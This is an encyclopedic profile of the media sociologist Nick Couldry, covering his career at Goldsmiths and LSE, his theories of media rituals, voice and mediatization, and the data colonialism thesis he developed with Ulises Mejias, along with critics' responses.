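# Nick Couldry: career, main books and the path from media rituals to data colonialism and AI

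## How did Nick Couldry become a media sociologist, and what posts has he held?

Nick Couldry is a British sociologist of media and culture. He is an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), where he held a chair in media, communications and social theory and is still a Professorial Research Fellow. In 2025 he became a Fellow of the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. He has written or edited 18 books. The early ones are mainly about the power of television and the press, and the recent ones about data, social media platforms and artificial intelligence. He and the communication scholar Ulises Mejias developed the theory of "data colonialism", according to which the large-scale taking of data from human life is a new stage of colonialism.

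### Law, music and a new degree

Couldry began studying media in his thirties, after a career as a solicitor. In LSE's *Spotlight On... Nick Couldry*, an interview for students, he says he had wanted to teach from an early age, but he was the first person in his family to go to university and could not see how he could have an academic career. He read classics with philosophy at Oxford and took a first in 1981. He wanted to continue studying but did not know what or how, and followed his father into the law "with many misgivings".

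He passed the Law Society's final examination with honours in 1983, according to Academia Europaea's *Nick Couldry*, the biography kept by a European academy of scholars to which he belongs. His legal work was commercial. He served in the company and banking departments of Clifford Chance, a large City of London firm, and worked for the Commonwealth Development Corporation, the British government's investor in poorer countries. (The dates that Academia Europaea gives for these jobs run as late as 2003, when he had been teaching at universities for eight years, so they must be misprints.)

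In his thirties, Couldry gave up the law to try music. He also co-founded London's Secret Spaces, which the British Academy's *Professor Nick Couldry FBA* describes as an art event promoter. When he left the law he also decided to study again, and a chance connection led him to an MA in Media and Communications that Goldsmiths, a college of the University of London, was starting that year. He knew nothing about media when he enrolled, but he says that within a few months he had found the subject that would occupy him for the rest of his life. He completed the MA in 1994 and a PhD in the same subject, also at the University of London, in 1998.

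Couldry singles out three of his teachers at Goldsmiths: James Curran, a historian of the press and broadcasting; David Morley, known for research on how viewers interpret television; and Valerie Walkerdine, a psychologist who writes on class and gender. He and Curran later edited *Contesting Media Power* (2003), a collection on alternative media.

### The question about trust

Couldry was attracted by the thought that the way media organise social life might be changing deeply, rather than by media as such. At first he could say only that his research would have something to do with space and society. He remembers environmental protest, the arrival of reality TV and the spread of online access as the issues of his time as an MA student in the 1990s.

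Couldry's work gradually came to focus on why people believe, or even trust, media institutions. A fairly small number of broadcasters and newspapers hold most of the power to tell the stories of what happens in the world. Couldry finds that concentration rather arbitrary, since people could share the power far more widely.

He uses the term "symbolic power" for those institutions' power to define what counts as social reality. When a broadcaster's editors choose what leads the evening news, for example, they help to settle what a whole country takes to be happening and who in it matters. This differs from a court's power to imprison people or an employer's power to stop their wages.

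The idea draws on the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose theory Couldry had to adapt. Bourdieu pictured society as a set of "fields", such as art, law or science, in which people compete for different prizes under different rules. Other researchers had already treated media production as one of these fields. In *Media, symbolic power and the limits of Bourdieu's field theory*, Couldry (2003) argued that this approach can explain how journalists and producers compete with one another, but not how media representations affect people in every field at once. He used a less familiar part of Bourdieu's writing to argue that media power is more like the symbolic power of the state than like success in one profession. The state's symbolic power also reaches across fields. For example, a qualification that the state recognises has value in many walks of life, well outside the school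 that granted it.

LSE's *Professor Nick Couldry* describes a basic paradox running through his career. Information and communication technologies present people with a "reality" every day, so they easily come to seem like second nature, and arrangements that people ought to be able to contest look too solid to challenge. His early books, *The Place of Media Power* (2000) and *Media Rituals* (2003), examine how this happens with television and the press. He later applied the same concept to digital systems, arguing that algorithms that measure what people do online now build social reality as much as large-scale media stories do.

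### Goldsmiths and LSE

Couldry has spent nearly all his academic career at two London institutions, Goldsmiths and LSE. He left Goldsmiths for LSE in 2001, went back to Goldsmiths as a professor in 2006, and returned to LSE in September 2013.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | Goldsmiths | Visiting tutor |
| 1998–2000 | Goldsmiths | Lecturer in Media and Communications |
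| 2001–2003 | LSE | Lecturer in Media, Communication and Culture |
| 2003–2005 | LSE | Senior lecturer |
| 2005–2006 | LSE | Reader (the rank just below professor) |
| 2006–2013 | Goldsmiths | Professor of Media and Communications |
| 2007–2013 | Goldsmiths | Founder and director, Centre for the Study of Global Media and Democracy |
| 2010–2013 | Goldsmiths | Joint head of department |
| From 2013 | LSE | Professor of Media, Communications and Social Theory, now emeritus |
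| From 2014 | LSE | Head of the Department of Media and Communications, a post he no longer holds |

Couldry started late but rose quickly, going from visiting tutor to professor in eleven years. By then he had published four books of his own and co-edited two collections.

When Couldry first arrived at LSE, its Department of Media and Communications did not yet exist. It opened in 2003, according to his anniversary essay, *Twenty years of media and communications research* (Couldry, 2023). During this first period he also taught in the sociology department. Ten years later he returned to a chair with "social theory" in its title, and within about a year he was running the media department. From 2019–20 he taught an optional postgraduate course there called Media, Data and Social Order, a title that broadly reflects the direction his research had taken by then.

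Couldry's term as head of department had ended by the 2025/26 academic year, when Myria Georgiou, another professor in the department, greeted new students as head in *Head of Department Welcome*. He became professor emeritus between June 2023, when LSE still called him professor, and October 2025, when it announced a public lecture by him under the new title.

Couldry has continued his research as an emeritus professor, a status that normally means a professor has retired from the chair but kept the title. LSE lists several articles by him from 2025, including one with João Magalhães on Facebook's foundational technologies and one with Velislava Hillman on educational technology.

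### The Harvard affiliation

Since 2017 Couldry has also been a Faculty Associate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University. This is not a Harvard professorship. According to the centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, senior staff and faculty directors invite people to become faculty associates, nobody can apply, and involvement varies from person to person. Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain founded the centre at Harvard Law School in 1996, and it became a university-wide research centre in 2008. It awards no degrees and offers no courses.

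Couldry joined the Berkman Klein Center's 2017–18 group of associates while holding his LSE chair. Associates generally keep their jobs elsewhere. The two who joined in 2025, for instance, teach law at Washington University and statistics at the University of Toronto, according to the centre's *BKC Welcomes 2025-26 New Community Members* (2025). Fellows, by contrast, come for a year and mostly work on site in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

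His work there consisted mostly of talks and joint writing. In October 2017 he gave a lecture on "deep mediatization", the term he and the German media scholar Andreas Hepp use for the stage at which digital media and data underlie most of social life. In September 2019 he and Mejias presented their book *The Costs of Connection* at the centre.

The affiliation also brought him into American arguments about regulation. Dipayan Ghosh joined the centre as an affiliate in the same year as Couldry, and in 2020 they wrote together for *Slate* and *The Washington Post*. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, the second article argued that the lawsuits then under way against Facebook were too narrow, because the problem was the company's business model and not only which apps it owned. In 2023 he and four co-authors urged the US government, in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, to be bold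 in regulating AI and data collection. One of the co-authors, Russell Newman, was a fellow associate of the centre, as was Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. Couldry and Mejias founded Tierra Común, a network of researchers and activists concerned with data colonialism, with Ricaurte.

Couldry appears still to be a faculty associate at the Berkman Klein Center. LSE's notice for his October 2025 lecture, *The Space of the World*, lists this as a present role, and the centre's *People* directory, which keeps alumni on a separate list, still includes him. The British Academy's biography is ambiguous because it says only that he "has been" a faculty associate, in a sentence that also covers his past visiting professorships.

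### Visiting posts, the social progress panel and honours

Couldry's other appointments abroad were mostly visits. He was a visiting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2018, and has held visiting positions at the universities of Pennsylvania, Stockholm, Södertörn, Roskilde, Toulouse and Utrecht, and at the University of Technology Sydney. RMIT University in Melbourne, where he had also been a visitor, made him an adjunct professor, an honorary post too, in June 2014.

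Couldry's largest collective project outside the two London departments was the International Panel on Social Progress, an international group of academics who set out to assess how societies might become fairer. He was one of its coordinating lead authors from 2015 to 2017. The panel's 22-chapter report, *Rethinking Society for the 21st Century*, came out in 2018. Couldry led the chapter on media and communications jointly with Clemencia Rodriguez, a scholar of community media. He had argued since the 1990s that questions about media belong roughly there, in a general account of society alongside work from other disciplines.

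The American library magazine *Choice* named Couldry's *Media, Society, World* (2012) one of its outstanding academic titles of 2013. The German Communication Association gave its 2017 theory prize to *The Mediated Construction of Reality*, which he wrote with Hepp. He holds honorary doctorates from Södertörn University in Sweden (2015) and Tampere University in Finland.

Academia Europaea elected Couldry to its film, media and visual studies section in 2016, and the British Academy elected him in July 2025. The British Academy lists his areas of work as democracy and the value of voice, the effects of large-scale data extraction and artificial intelligence on society, and social media platforms. Also in 2025, the Union for Democratic Communications, an organisation of critical media scholars and activists, gave him its Dallas Smythe Award. The award is named after a Canadian economist who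 argued that commercial broadcasters sell their audience's attention to advertisers.

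## What did he argue about media before he turned to data?

### The myth of the mediated centre

Couldry first fully explained why people trust the media in *The Place of Media Power*. He argued that people accept the authority of broadcasters and newspapers because they take for granted that society has a centre and that the media give access to it. Three years later, he extended the argument in *Media Rituals*, which calls this belief "the myth of the mediated centre" (Couldry, 2003). Viewers commonly treat the evening news as a report from that centre, but a country of sixty million people has no single place where its life comes together.

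Couldry's argument starts from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In 1912 Durkheim proposed that religion grew out of gatherings at which members of a group focus on a shared object, such as a totem, and feel part of something larger than their own lives. He thought people learn to divide the world into sacred and profane things from such moments. Later scholars applied the idea to television. In *Media Events* (1992), Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz treated live broadcasts of major public occasions as ceremonies that bring a society together and renew people's loyalty to it.

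Couldry kept Durkheim's interest in categories but dropped the assumption that rituals hold societies together. In *Media rituals*, a chapter that draws on the book, Couldry (2005) denied that broadcasts bring people together in this way. He argued that even the biggest media events only come close, so their apparent success needs explaining.

Couldry drew his explanation from Bourdieu, who had written about ceremonies that turn boys into men. These ceremonies mark a boy's change of status, but Bourdieu thought their more important effect was on the division between males, who can undergo them, and females, who never can. By taking that division for granted, the ceremonies make it seem natural.

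A media ritual, in Couldry's sense, is a patterned action organised around media that makes their special authority seem natural. When people rush towards a celebrity or hang back, for example, they act on a distinction between a "media person" and an "ordinary person". That distinction is part of a wider ranking, in which whatever appears in the media counts for more than whatever does not. The ranking depends on the idea that the media represent society itself. People don't need to hold this idea consciously, but acting on it makes it feel more solid. "Liveness" has a similar effect, because what is on air now passes for society's current reality and so outranks what was on an hour ago.

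### Visitors to the Coronation Street set

Couldry had worked this out partly by interviewing visitors to Granada Studios Tour in Manchester in the 1990s. The attraction included the outdoor set of *Coronation Street*, Britain's longest-running prime-time soap opera. Commentators had tended to dismiss such places as fakes. In *The view from inside the 'simulacrum'* (1998), he used the interviews, held on site and in visitors' homes, to explore why people spent time and money to see something they had already seen many times on television.

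Visitors to the *Coronation Street* set in Manchester knew that it was a set. Couldry (2001), in *The hidden injuries of media power*, quotes a visitor named John, who did not want to see a *Coronation Street* exhibition that the same company ran in Blackpool because it was "not the real one". The Manchester street was real to him because the actors worked there and the cameras filmed there. So the attraction was the place of filming more than the fictional street.

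Visitors also performed small, formal acts once they arrived. Michael, an Irish fan, walked from the pub to the corner shop, looked through the windows and letter boxes, and touched the stone cladding of number 9. "I feel like a star", he wrote. John felt privileged just to turn the doorknob of the pub, though he had never expected to get in. Couldry reads these acts as a performance at a boundary between the "ordinary world" of viewers and the "media world".

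Peter, a catering worker who had applied several times to be an extra, shows most clearly how appearing on television would have given an ordinary action a different status. He did not want to speak, and would have been happy to walk into the programme's newsagent, order a paper and walk out again. On Couldry's account, each visit therefore confirms that the world of television is separate from the ordinary world and ranks above it. It also hides how messy the division is, since television recruits its staff and takes many of its themes from ordinary life.

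The "injury" in the article's title comes from Richard Sennett and Jonathan Cobb's *The Hidden Injuries of Class* (1972), about people who see their low class position as a measure of their worth. Couldry thinks something similar happens with media. People come to accept that it is somehow justified for others to speak to the world at large while they do not.

He compared these "pilgrims" with people who met the media without choosing to. In 1995 residents of Brightlingsea, an English port, protested against the export of live calves and lambs. Almost none of them had protested before. Rachel, a social services worker, told him that she used to feel something like awe towards television people, but lost it once she could compare the coverage with what she had seen herself. She was still shocked to open *The Independent* and find a picture of the woman who helped local children across the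 road, surrounded by police: "Her picture in the paper, but her on the corner."

This is not much evidence for a claim about a whole society, and Couldry calls the claim a broad hypothesis for which he can offer only limited support. People who travel to a soap opera's set are unusually interested in television. He also argues that people who mock the line between media and ordinary people still reproduce it, which makes it hard to imagine behaviour that would count against him. The protesters are more useful here because their belief in the media did weaken, and they could say why.

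The concept is also imprecise. In *Media Rituals*, the attention people pay when they hear that a celebrity has entered the room counts as a media ritual. The later chapter treats a similar case as part of the everyday background from which rituals arise, and leaves the boundary to be decided case by case. Several scholars had already objected that "ritual" was too vague a term for media research. Pawlett (2017), in *‘Media Events’ reconsidered*, instead defends ritual theory against Couldry's criticism that it divides the world too crudely in two.

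### Simon Cottle's rival account

Simon Cottle, a media scholar at Cardiff University, wanted to keep the idea of ritual but apply it to exceptional events. In *Mediatized rituals*, Cottle (2006) worried that research on everyday viewing loses sight of politics. He uses the term "mediatized rituals" for exceptional events in which media go beyond reporting and rouse shared feelings and solidarities around an idea of how society ought to be.

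Cottle's six types are moral panics, celebratory media events, conflict-ridden media events, disasters, scandals and long-running public crises. Some support the existing order. In a moral panic, coverage unites people against a supposed threat. But his main point is that others can damage those in power. A government cannot plan a disaster as it plans a coronation, so reporters may find officials unprepared. He includes Hurricane Katrina, which struck the United States in 2005, among the disasters whose coverage can open the way to criticism of the authorities. A public crisis can go further, because it unfolds over months and coverage keeps returning to the gap between how things are and how they should be.

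Couldry and the communication scholar Eric Rothenbuhler answered in the same journal with *Review essay* (2007). In that essay, the dispute centred on functionalism, the habit of explaining a social practice by how it helps hold society together. In his reply, *'Mediatized rituals'* (2008), Cottle found it baffling that they repeatedly linked him with the sociology of fifty years earlier.

The charge has some basis, because Cottle writes in his definition that mediatized rituals "serve to" sustain or mobilise solidarities, and he treats those solidarities as real results. Couldry would first ask who claims that a solidarity exists, and who gains from the claim. But Cottle's account is still far from classical functionalism, because he allows for several competing solidarities and refuses to say in advance whether a ritual will help or harm the established order. His account better explains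 how coverage of a hurricane can hurt a government, while Couldry's better explains why the coverage has such authority.

### Media as practice

The visitors and protesters had told Couldry things he could not have learned by analysing episodes of *Coronation Street* or Granada's accounts. In his 2004 article *Theorising media as practice*, he generalised from this, proposing that media research start with what people do in relation to media, in every kind of situation. Researchers had long argued instead about whether media directly affect people, and whether the economics of the industry matters more than how audiences interpret programmes.

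For example, three people might watch the same televised football match, one as a devoted fan, another because friends are meeting in a pub, and a third to spend an hour with a child. A study of the broadcast, or of how each viewer understood it, would group them as one audience, whereas a study of practices would treat them as doing three different things, only one of which is mainly about football.

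Couldry also wanted to know how media shape other practices. For example, politicians who plan their day around broadcast deadlines are doing politics, but media influence how they do it. In this wider view, media rituals are one kind of practice among many, interesting because they may help to fix the categories people use elsewhere.

The proposal lasted. More than fifteen years later, Burchell, Driessens and Mattoni (2020) edited a journal section that took stock of practice research and dated its concerted use in media studies to Couldry's article. Couldry returned to the theme in *Media, Society, World*. In Culture Digitally's *Dialogue*, the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi welcomed "practices" as an escape from the banality of talking about media "uses". But many studies now use the term "media practices" without drawing on practice theory.

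### The Public Connection study

Couldry applied the approach in a study with his LSE colleague Sonia Livingstone and the media researcher Tim Markham. Theories of democracy generally assume that citizens pay some attention to a public world where people deal with matters of shared concern. The three researchers called this attention "public connection". They wanted to know whether people in Britain had it and whether media sustained it.

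They asked 37 people from six regions of England to keep diaries for up to three months in 2004, and interviewed them before and afterwards. The diarists decided for themselves which issues were public and whether media had anything to do with them. A telephone survey of 1,017 people followed in June 2005. The main results appeared in *Media Consumption and Public Engagement* (2007), whose subtitle, *Beyond the Presumption of Attention*, refers to the assumption they were testing.

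Most of the diarists had a public connection, and media helped most of them maintain it. They followed issues and often discussed them with friends, family or colleagues, but they described few ways for this talk to lead to action. The researchers attributed this less to apathy than to a lack of places where ordinary discussion connects to political decisions.

Couldry and Markham also tested a hopeful idea then common in cultural studies, that celebrity culture might draw otherwise disengaged people into public life. The diarists did not connect celebrity stories with public issues in their own accounts. In the survey, the people who particularly followed celebrities were the least engaged in politics. These findings do not support the idea, though a survey of this kind cannot show that celebrity news put people off politics.

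Anyone willing to keep a diary about public issues for three months is probably more attentive than average, so the 37 diarists cannot show how common public connection is, though the survey partly makes up for that. The results also complicate the myth of the mediated centre, because many participants did depend on media to follow matters that concerned everyone, even if media may exaggerate their place in society. They lacked a way to make their own views count.

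### Voice, and what neoliberalism leaves out

*Why Voice Matters* (2010) is about that lack. Couldry treats voice as both a process and a value. The process is giving an account of one's life and its conditions. Treating voice as a value means choosing to favour ways of organising life and resources that respect this process.

The second sense is necessary because people can speak at length without their words having any effect. An employer may run a yearly staff survey, publish the comments and then ignore them when making decisions. The staff have voice as a process, but the firm does not value it. For the same reason, Couldry was unconvinced that more phone-ins, comment pages and reality shows meant more voice.

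His main target is neoliberalism, which he defines as the doctrine that markets should be the reference point for all of social and political life. He thinks it denies voice without censoring anybody. If market performance is the final test of a policy, a person's account of what the policy has done to them is not a reason to change it. In a 2008 article, he had described reality television as neoliberalism's "secret theater". Contestants in a programme like *Big Brother* must accept an authority they cannot question, work as a team while competing, and stay cheerful under constant observation. He saw the same demands in much modern service work, where they are harder to present as fun.

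A defender of markets could reply that customers and workers make themselves heard by leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit", in contrast to "voice". But the company then learns only that someone has left, not the person's account of why. Couldry's argument is strongest for people without savings or alternatives, who cannot leave. It is less clear how a large institution that valued voice would choose between conflicting accounts, as governments have to do every day.

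### Mediation or mediatization?

By the late 2000s many more people could publish accounts of their lives online, and Couldry needed a way to think about the possible consequences. One candidate was "mediatization", a term that Stig Hjarvard, Winfried Schulz, Friedrich Krotz and others were developing for the long-term social and cultural change that comes with changes in media. In *Mediatization or Mediation*, Couldry (2008) compared it with "mediation" as his late LSE colleague Roger Silverstone had used the word.

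Couldry accepted much of the case for mediatization. He agreed that politicians can no longer do politics without appearing in the media, and that some weddings have taken on features of televised ones. But he objected to the idea that a single "media logic" replaces older ways of doing things throughout society.

One of Couldry's examples was cabinet meetings under Britain's New Labour government. Christopher Foster, a retired civil servant, had written that these meetings had gone from open policy discussions to brief reviews of how the media would receive decisions ministers had already made elsewhere. Media pressure may well have caused this, but national governments had also lost power to international markets, which left them less to discuss. A researcher who looks only for media logic will miss the second cause.

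Couldry saw a different kind of difficulty in how young people used MySpace, an early social network. David Brake had found that they kept personal material off their pages because they feared what hostile people at school or nearby might do with it. They were defending an older boundary between private and public. If the format simply imposed its logic, their private stories should have become public.

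Silverstone's "mediation" allowed for influence in more than one direction. Media change people's surroundings, which alters how people later make and understand media. Couldry thought "dialectic", Silverstone's word for this process, was too friendly. It suggests a conversation, but some participants can never influence others. Personal stories online might circulate only among the people who tell them. In the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's history, the printed book changed religion and politics with the help of churches, schools, parties and journals. Couldry concluded that a new way of telling stories would need similar support before it could redistribute power.

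In the article, Couldry preferred "mediation" to "mediatization" for the case he was discussing, but concluded that the two concepts were complementary and that researchers needed both. Finnemann (2011), in *Mediatization theory and digital media*, went too far in reading the article as a rejection of mediatization.

### The work with Andreas Hepp

Five years later, in 2013, Couldry was promoting the term. He and Hepp introduced a special issue of the journal *Communication Theory* on mediatization and distinguished two research traditions. The institutionalist tradition studies how politics, religion and other fields adapt to the rules of media institutions. The social-constructivist tradition, to which they belong, studies how people build their social world through communication and how this process changes as their media change. They used "mediation" for communication in general and "mediatization"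 for the connection between changes in media and changes in culture and society.

*The Mediated Construction of Reality* (2016) developed the second tradition into a social theory. Its title echoes Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which explained how people come to share a world that feels solid and given. Berger and Luckmann took face-to-face conversation as their model and paid little attention to media. Couldry and Hepp argue that an account of how people build a shared world can no longer leave media out, if it ever could.

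They describe mediatization as a series of waves. Mechanisation brought the printing press, electrification brought the telegraph and broadcasting, and digitalisation brought computers, the internet and mobile phones. Datafication may be the start of another wave. Deep mediatization belongs to the digital part of this history. For example, when school friends use a messaging app, the app carries their messages but also helps shape the group by recording who belongs, storing its past messages and showing who has read what. The company that runs the app sets the rules and collects the data.

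Couldry and Hepp analysed such cases using the term "figuration", which they borrowed from the sociologist Norbert Elias. He used it for a network of people who depend on one another, such as the partners in a dance. Families, firms and online groups are all figurations, and each now depends on a particular mix of media. A family and a newsroom can use the same platform and change in different ways, so this approach doesn't assume a single media logic.

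In 2008 Couldry had said that he had no problem with "mediatization" as a catch-all word for the social changes that follow from media. He objected to explaining those changes by a single mechanism working in one direction. The definition he adopted with Hepp contains no such mechanism, so he could accept the word without giving up his objection. Changing terms also solved a problem he had noticed with his earlier choice, "mediation." Scholars used that word for everything from teaching to money, and some even used it for the linear media logic he wanted to avoid.

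### Does mediatization explain anything?

The broader definition has a drawback. Corner (2018), in *‘Mediatization’*, writes that he has yet to be convinced that mediatization adds any significant new approach to the study of media and society. As a journal editor, he had often seen authors use the word in an abstract or title without defining it, apparently to sound up to date. David Deacon and James Stanyer had made a longer version of the case in 2014, after surveying journal articles from 2002 to 2012. They thought mediatization researchers of both traditions tended to treat "the media" as a cause of historical change without showing how the cause worked or ruling out others.

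Hepp, Hjarvard and Lundby (2015), in *Mediatization*, replied that Deacon and Stanyer had confused focusing on media, as any specialist focuses on a subject, with claiming that media are the main cause of what researchers find. They argued that mediatization research studies how changes in media and changes in other parts of society affect each other.

That is a fair answer to the charge about causes, at least for work like Couldry and Hepp's, but it is a weaker answer to Corner's doubt. If mediatization covers every connection between media change and social change, no finding could show that it is not happening. Couldry had noticed this difficulty in the 2008 article, where he remarked that defining "mediation" as the overall difference media make gets no further than the catch-all use of "mediatization". Deep mediatization is a more definite claim, because researchers can check how far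 a school, a family or a government department depends on digital platforms and the data they collect.

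## How did he arrive at data colonialism, and what do critics say?

### From television to analytics

Couldry began to study data while supervising a Goldsmiths project on digital storytelling in Salford, near Manchester, in 2012 and 2013. He had expected to look at stories told on video. In *Do mito do centro mediado ao mito do Big Data*, a lecture about how his thinking had changed, Couldry (2019) describes two surprises. The first was that social media had altered social life so deeply that he thought social theory needed reworking, a task he took up with Hepp. The second was that even groups that only uploaded videos to a website were paying attention to its "analytics", the figures that measure how a site performs. These figures were changing how organisations understood who they were and what they did.

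He called the study of this "social analytics". Carrigan (2014), in *Social analytics as an agenda for digital sociology*, quotes a definition that covers how people and organisations use data measures, including ones they have developed or adapted, for their own ends. For example, a community centre might notice that its films about local history attract more visitors than its event listings, and change what it films. In the main article on the idea, "Real social analytics" (2016), Couldry, Aristea Fotopoulou and Luke Dickens argued against the view that algorithms leave people with no agency.

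Couldry saw a gloomier picture in advertising. Advertisers who wanted large audiences had long paid for much of the news and entertainment that a whole country saw. In his book *Niche Envy*, the American media scholar Joseph Turow described marketers losing interest in the mass audience and tracking everything individual consumers did online. In 2009 Couldry asked whether this would undermine the myth of the mediated centre, and decided that it would not yet, because governments and civil society still needed a shared space for politics.

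By 2014 he and Turow were more worried, and they argued in a joint article that democracy needs content that a whole public shares, but that advertisers have less reason to pay for it when they can reach chosen individuals directly. In 2018 they proposed that media researchers should treat data extraction, as well as content, as central to what media companies do.

### The myth of big data

Couldry brought these changes together on 21 November 2013, in his inaugural lecture after returning to LSE. According to LSE's *A Necessary Disenchantment*, he analysed three "myths" about how people collect information and share knowledge. The published version, *A necessary disenchantment* (Couldry, 2014), treats the myths as successive but overlapping. The oldest is the myth of the mediated centre. The "myth of us" is the belief that the groups people form on commercial social media platforms are natural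 gatherings. The "myth of big data" is the belief that processing data on a huge scale is now the main way to know society.

He was especially concerned with how big data groups people. In the extract that Culture Digitally published as *A Necessary Disenchantment* (2013), he says that big data builds its populations piece by piece, bypassing older ideas of how people are related. An insurer might, for example, raise a driver's premium because she resembles other customers who shop late at night and change address often. Those customers don't know one another and have no name for what they share, so they can't argue about it together the way pensioners can argue about pensions.

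The lecture came five months after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. According to Culture Digitally, Couldry warned against blaming only "the big, bad state". He said companies such as Acxiom, which trades in personal data for marketing, also aspired to have everything. He thought societies were one step from making continuous surveillance "from all directions" the basis of social order.

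Couldry uses "datafication" for the pressure, felt almost everywhere, to turn all aspects of life into data from which someone can extract value, especially economic value. He was still asking who defines social reality. Television's authority depended on people watching it and believing in it, but a data broker can classify people who have never heard of it. Interviews like his with *Coronation Street* fans could therefore explain only part of this power, and he also needed an account of who takes the data and how they justify taking it.

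### Ulises Mejias and the Requerimiento

Mejias, a professor of communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego, supplied the comparison with colonialism. He had already published a critique of digital networks, *Off the Network* (2013). He comes from Mexico but has lived in the United States for more than half his life. In *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab* (Prithwi, 2025), he traces the idea to a day when he was reading the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish colonisers read aloud before they seized a town or village in the Americas.

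In the Requerimiento, the Spanish colonisers told the inhabitants to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church. If they resisted, the Spanish would take their property and might enslave them. The colonisers read it in Spanish to people who did not speak the language. Installing an app struck Mejias as similar. The user meets a long legal document that few people can follow, clicks "accept", and enters a binding contract that lets a company collect data.

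With both the Requerimiento and an app's terms, one side writes the terms and then treats a formality as consent. The comparison is much weaker on refusal, because a village that refused the Requerimiento faced war, while a person who refuses an app's terms usually just goes without the app. That can still be a real loss if an employer or a school requires the app.

Mejias was starting to work with Couldry around this time, and says Couldry immediately saw the idea's potential. According to their 2021 paper, *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, they began their joint work in January 2016 and first presented it at a conference in Colombia in July 2017. Their article "Data Colonialism" appeared online in 2018, and *The Costs of Connection* followed in 2019. Neither man is a historian of colonialism, and Mejias says they had to learn a great deal.

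### What the theory claims

Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now take human life itself, in the form of data, as colonisers once took land, natural resources and labour. In their theory, data colonialism occurs when someone converts aspects of people's lives into data for profit, on very unequal terms. They do not object to data as such, or to everything digital.

For this to happen, everyday activities first have to pass through systems that record them. Friends arranging a dinner, for example, might exchange messages, follow a map to the restaurant, pay by card and post photographs. None of them is working, but several companies now have data about the evening. In *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias call the resulting ties between people and companies "data relations", and the organisations that collect and use the data "the social quantification sector".

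Companies also need to justify claiming the data as their own. In Numerico's *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias* (2022), the two describe a colonial way of thinking in which data is supposedly abundant, has no real owner and is "just there for the taking", but is useless until a company with advanced technology refines it. Colonisers talked about land and labour in much the same way.

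The theory also adapts Marx, who argued that capitalism turns different kinds of work into abstract labour that employers can buy. Couldry and Mejias think datafication does something similar to life outside work. They add that companies never sell much of the data, because it is worth more to them if they keep it, and that even data with no direct use can raise a company's share price.

They most fear harm to what they call "the space of the self", the part of a person's life that must stay free from outside interference for the person to have any freedom at all. They think people become free through their relations with others, so they don't mean a right to be left alone. They take this view of freedom from Hegel and the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel, and see something similar in the southern African concept of ubuntu.

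Couldry and Mejias call this colonialism, rather than the more obvious "capitalism", for a historical reason. They cite the historian Sven Beckert, who argued that slavery and colonial conquest were at the core of capitalism's growth, and that employers first achieved all-encompassing control of workers on the cotton plantations of the American South. By this reasoning, seizing data may be preparing the way for whatever comes next, as seizing land and labour did for industrial capitalism. Their view also differs from that of Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) treats data extraction as a recent, deviant form of capitalism that governments could rein in. Couldry and Mejias think the remedy has to be a much deeper change in society.

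They do not claim that the two colonialisms are the same:

| | Historical colonialism | Data colonialism, according to Couldry and Mejias |
|---|---|---|
| What colonisers take | Land, natural resources and labour | Human life, as data |
| How they justify it | Progress, civilisation, salvation | Progress, science, "AI for social good" |
| Physical violence | Central | A smaller role, with more economic and symbolic violence |
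| Main powers | European empires | China and the West |
| Where it happens | Conquered territories | Potentially anywhere, with the worst effects where older colonialism left its mark |

They do not think the new form replaces the old one, whose effects continue. When people ask whether using TikTok makes them like a slave on a plantation, they answer "Obviously not". They point instead to workers in the Philippines who are paid very low wages to watch violent videos and flag them so that other people never see them.

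### *Data Grab* and Tierra Común

*Data Grab* (2024) presents the argument to general readers, as Penguin in Britain had suggested. It adds a "4X model", named after strategy games in which players explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Mejias says colonisers proceeded the same way, from "discovering" new worlds to putting down resistance. "Exterminate" is the hardest of the four to apply to data. Mejias includes symbolic violence under this term, such as the suppression of Indigenous knowledge, but using the same word for this and for killing makes the parallel look closer than it is.

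The book also describes large platforms as "data territories", each with its own boundaries and rules, and with software that determines what people inside can do. Mejias compares the terms of service to a constitution. He also stresses that colonialism was always a partnership between states and companies, such as the British state and the East India Company. He sees the same partnership in the government contracts and subsidies that helped Elon Musk's companies grow.

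One of their historical cases involves the telegraph. *Colonialismo de datos* (Couldry and Mejías, 2026), a book extract in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, describes how King Lobengula's advisers distrusted the telegraph wires that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was putting up in the late nineteenth century. Lobengula ruled the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, and his advisers thought the white men would use the wires to tie him up. The company did not do this, but the telegraph helped it coordinate its troops when it went to war with the Ndebele in 1893. By 1930 European immigrants, about 5 per cent of the population, held around half the land.

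Couldry and Mejias borrow their scheme for resisting data colonialism from Latin American activists, who work within the system, against it and beyond it. That means putting pressure on governments, protesting, and building technologies that do not depend on extraction. The two see a role for regulation but doubt that it will ever be enough. They like a proposal to stop data from moving between contexts, so that an employer or insurer could never use what an educational platform had collected. They complain that EU legislation has moved in the opposite direction.

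The Tierra Común network, which they founded with Ricaurte in 2020, puts some of this into practice. Most of its members are activist scholars and educators from Latin America. Mejias says that researchers in poorer countries often find it easier to connect with colleagues in rich ones than with each other. He considers this a legacy of colonialism, and the network tries to correct it. Mejias, Couldry and Juan Ortiz Freuler also helped create the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that refused to join either side in the Cold War. It calls for taxes and sanctions on big technology companies, boycotts of extractive technologies, and an end to public bodies' use of the companies' "free" products.

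### Who had the idea first?

Couldry and Mejias's publisher calls them the founders of the concept of data colonialism. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, gives others much more credit. He reviews precedents for the critique and shows that digital rights activists from the Global South had been developing and popularising such ideas for a decade. He argues that their work helps explain why scholars in several disciplines arrived at similar theories at about the same time.

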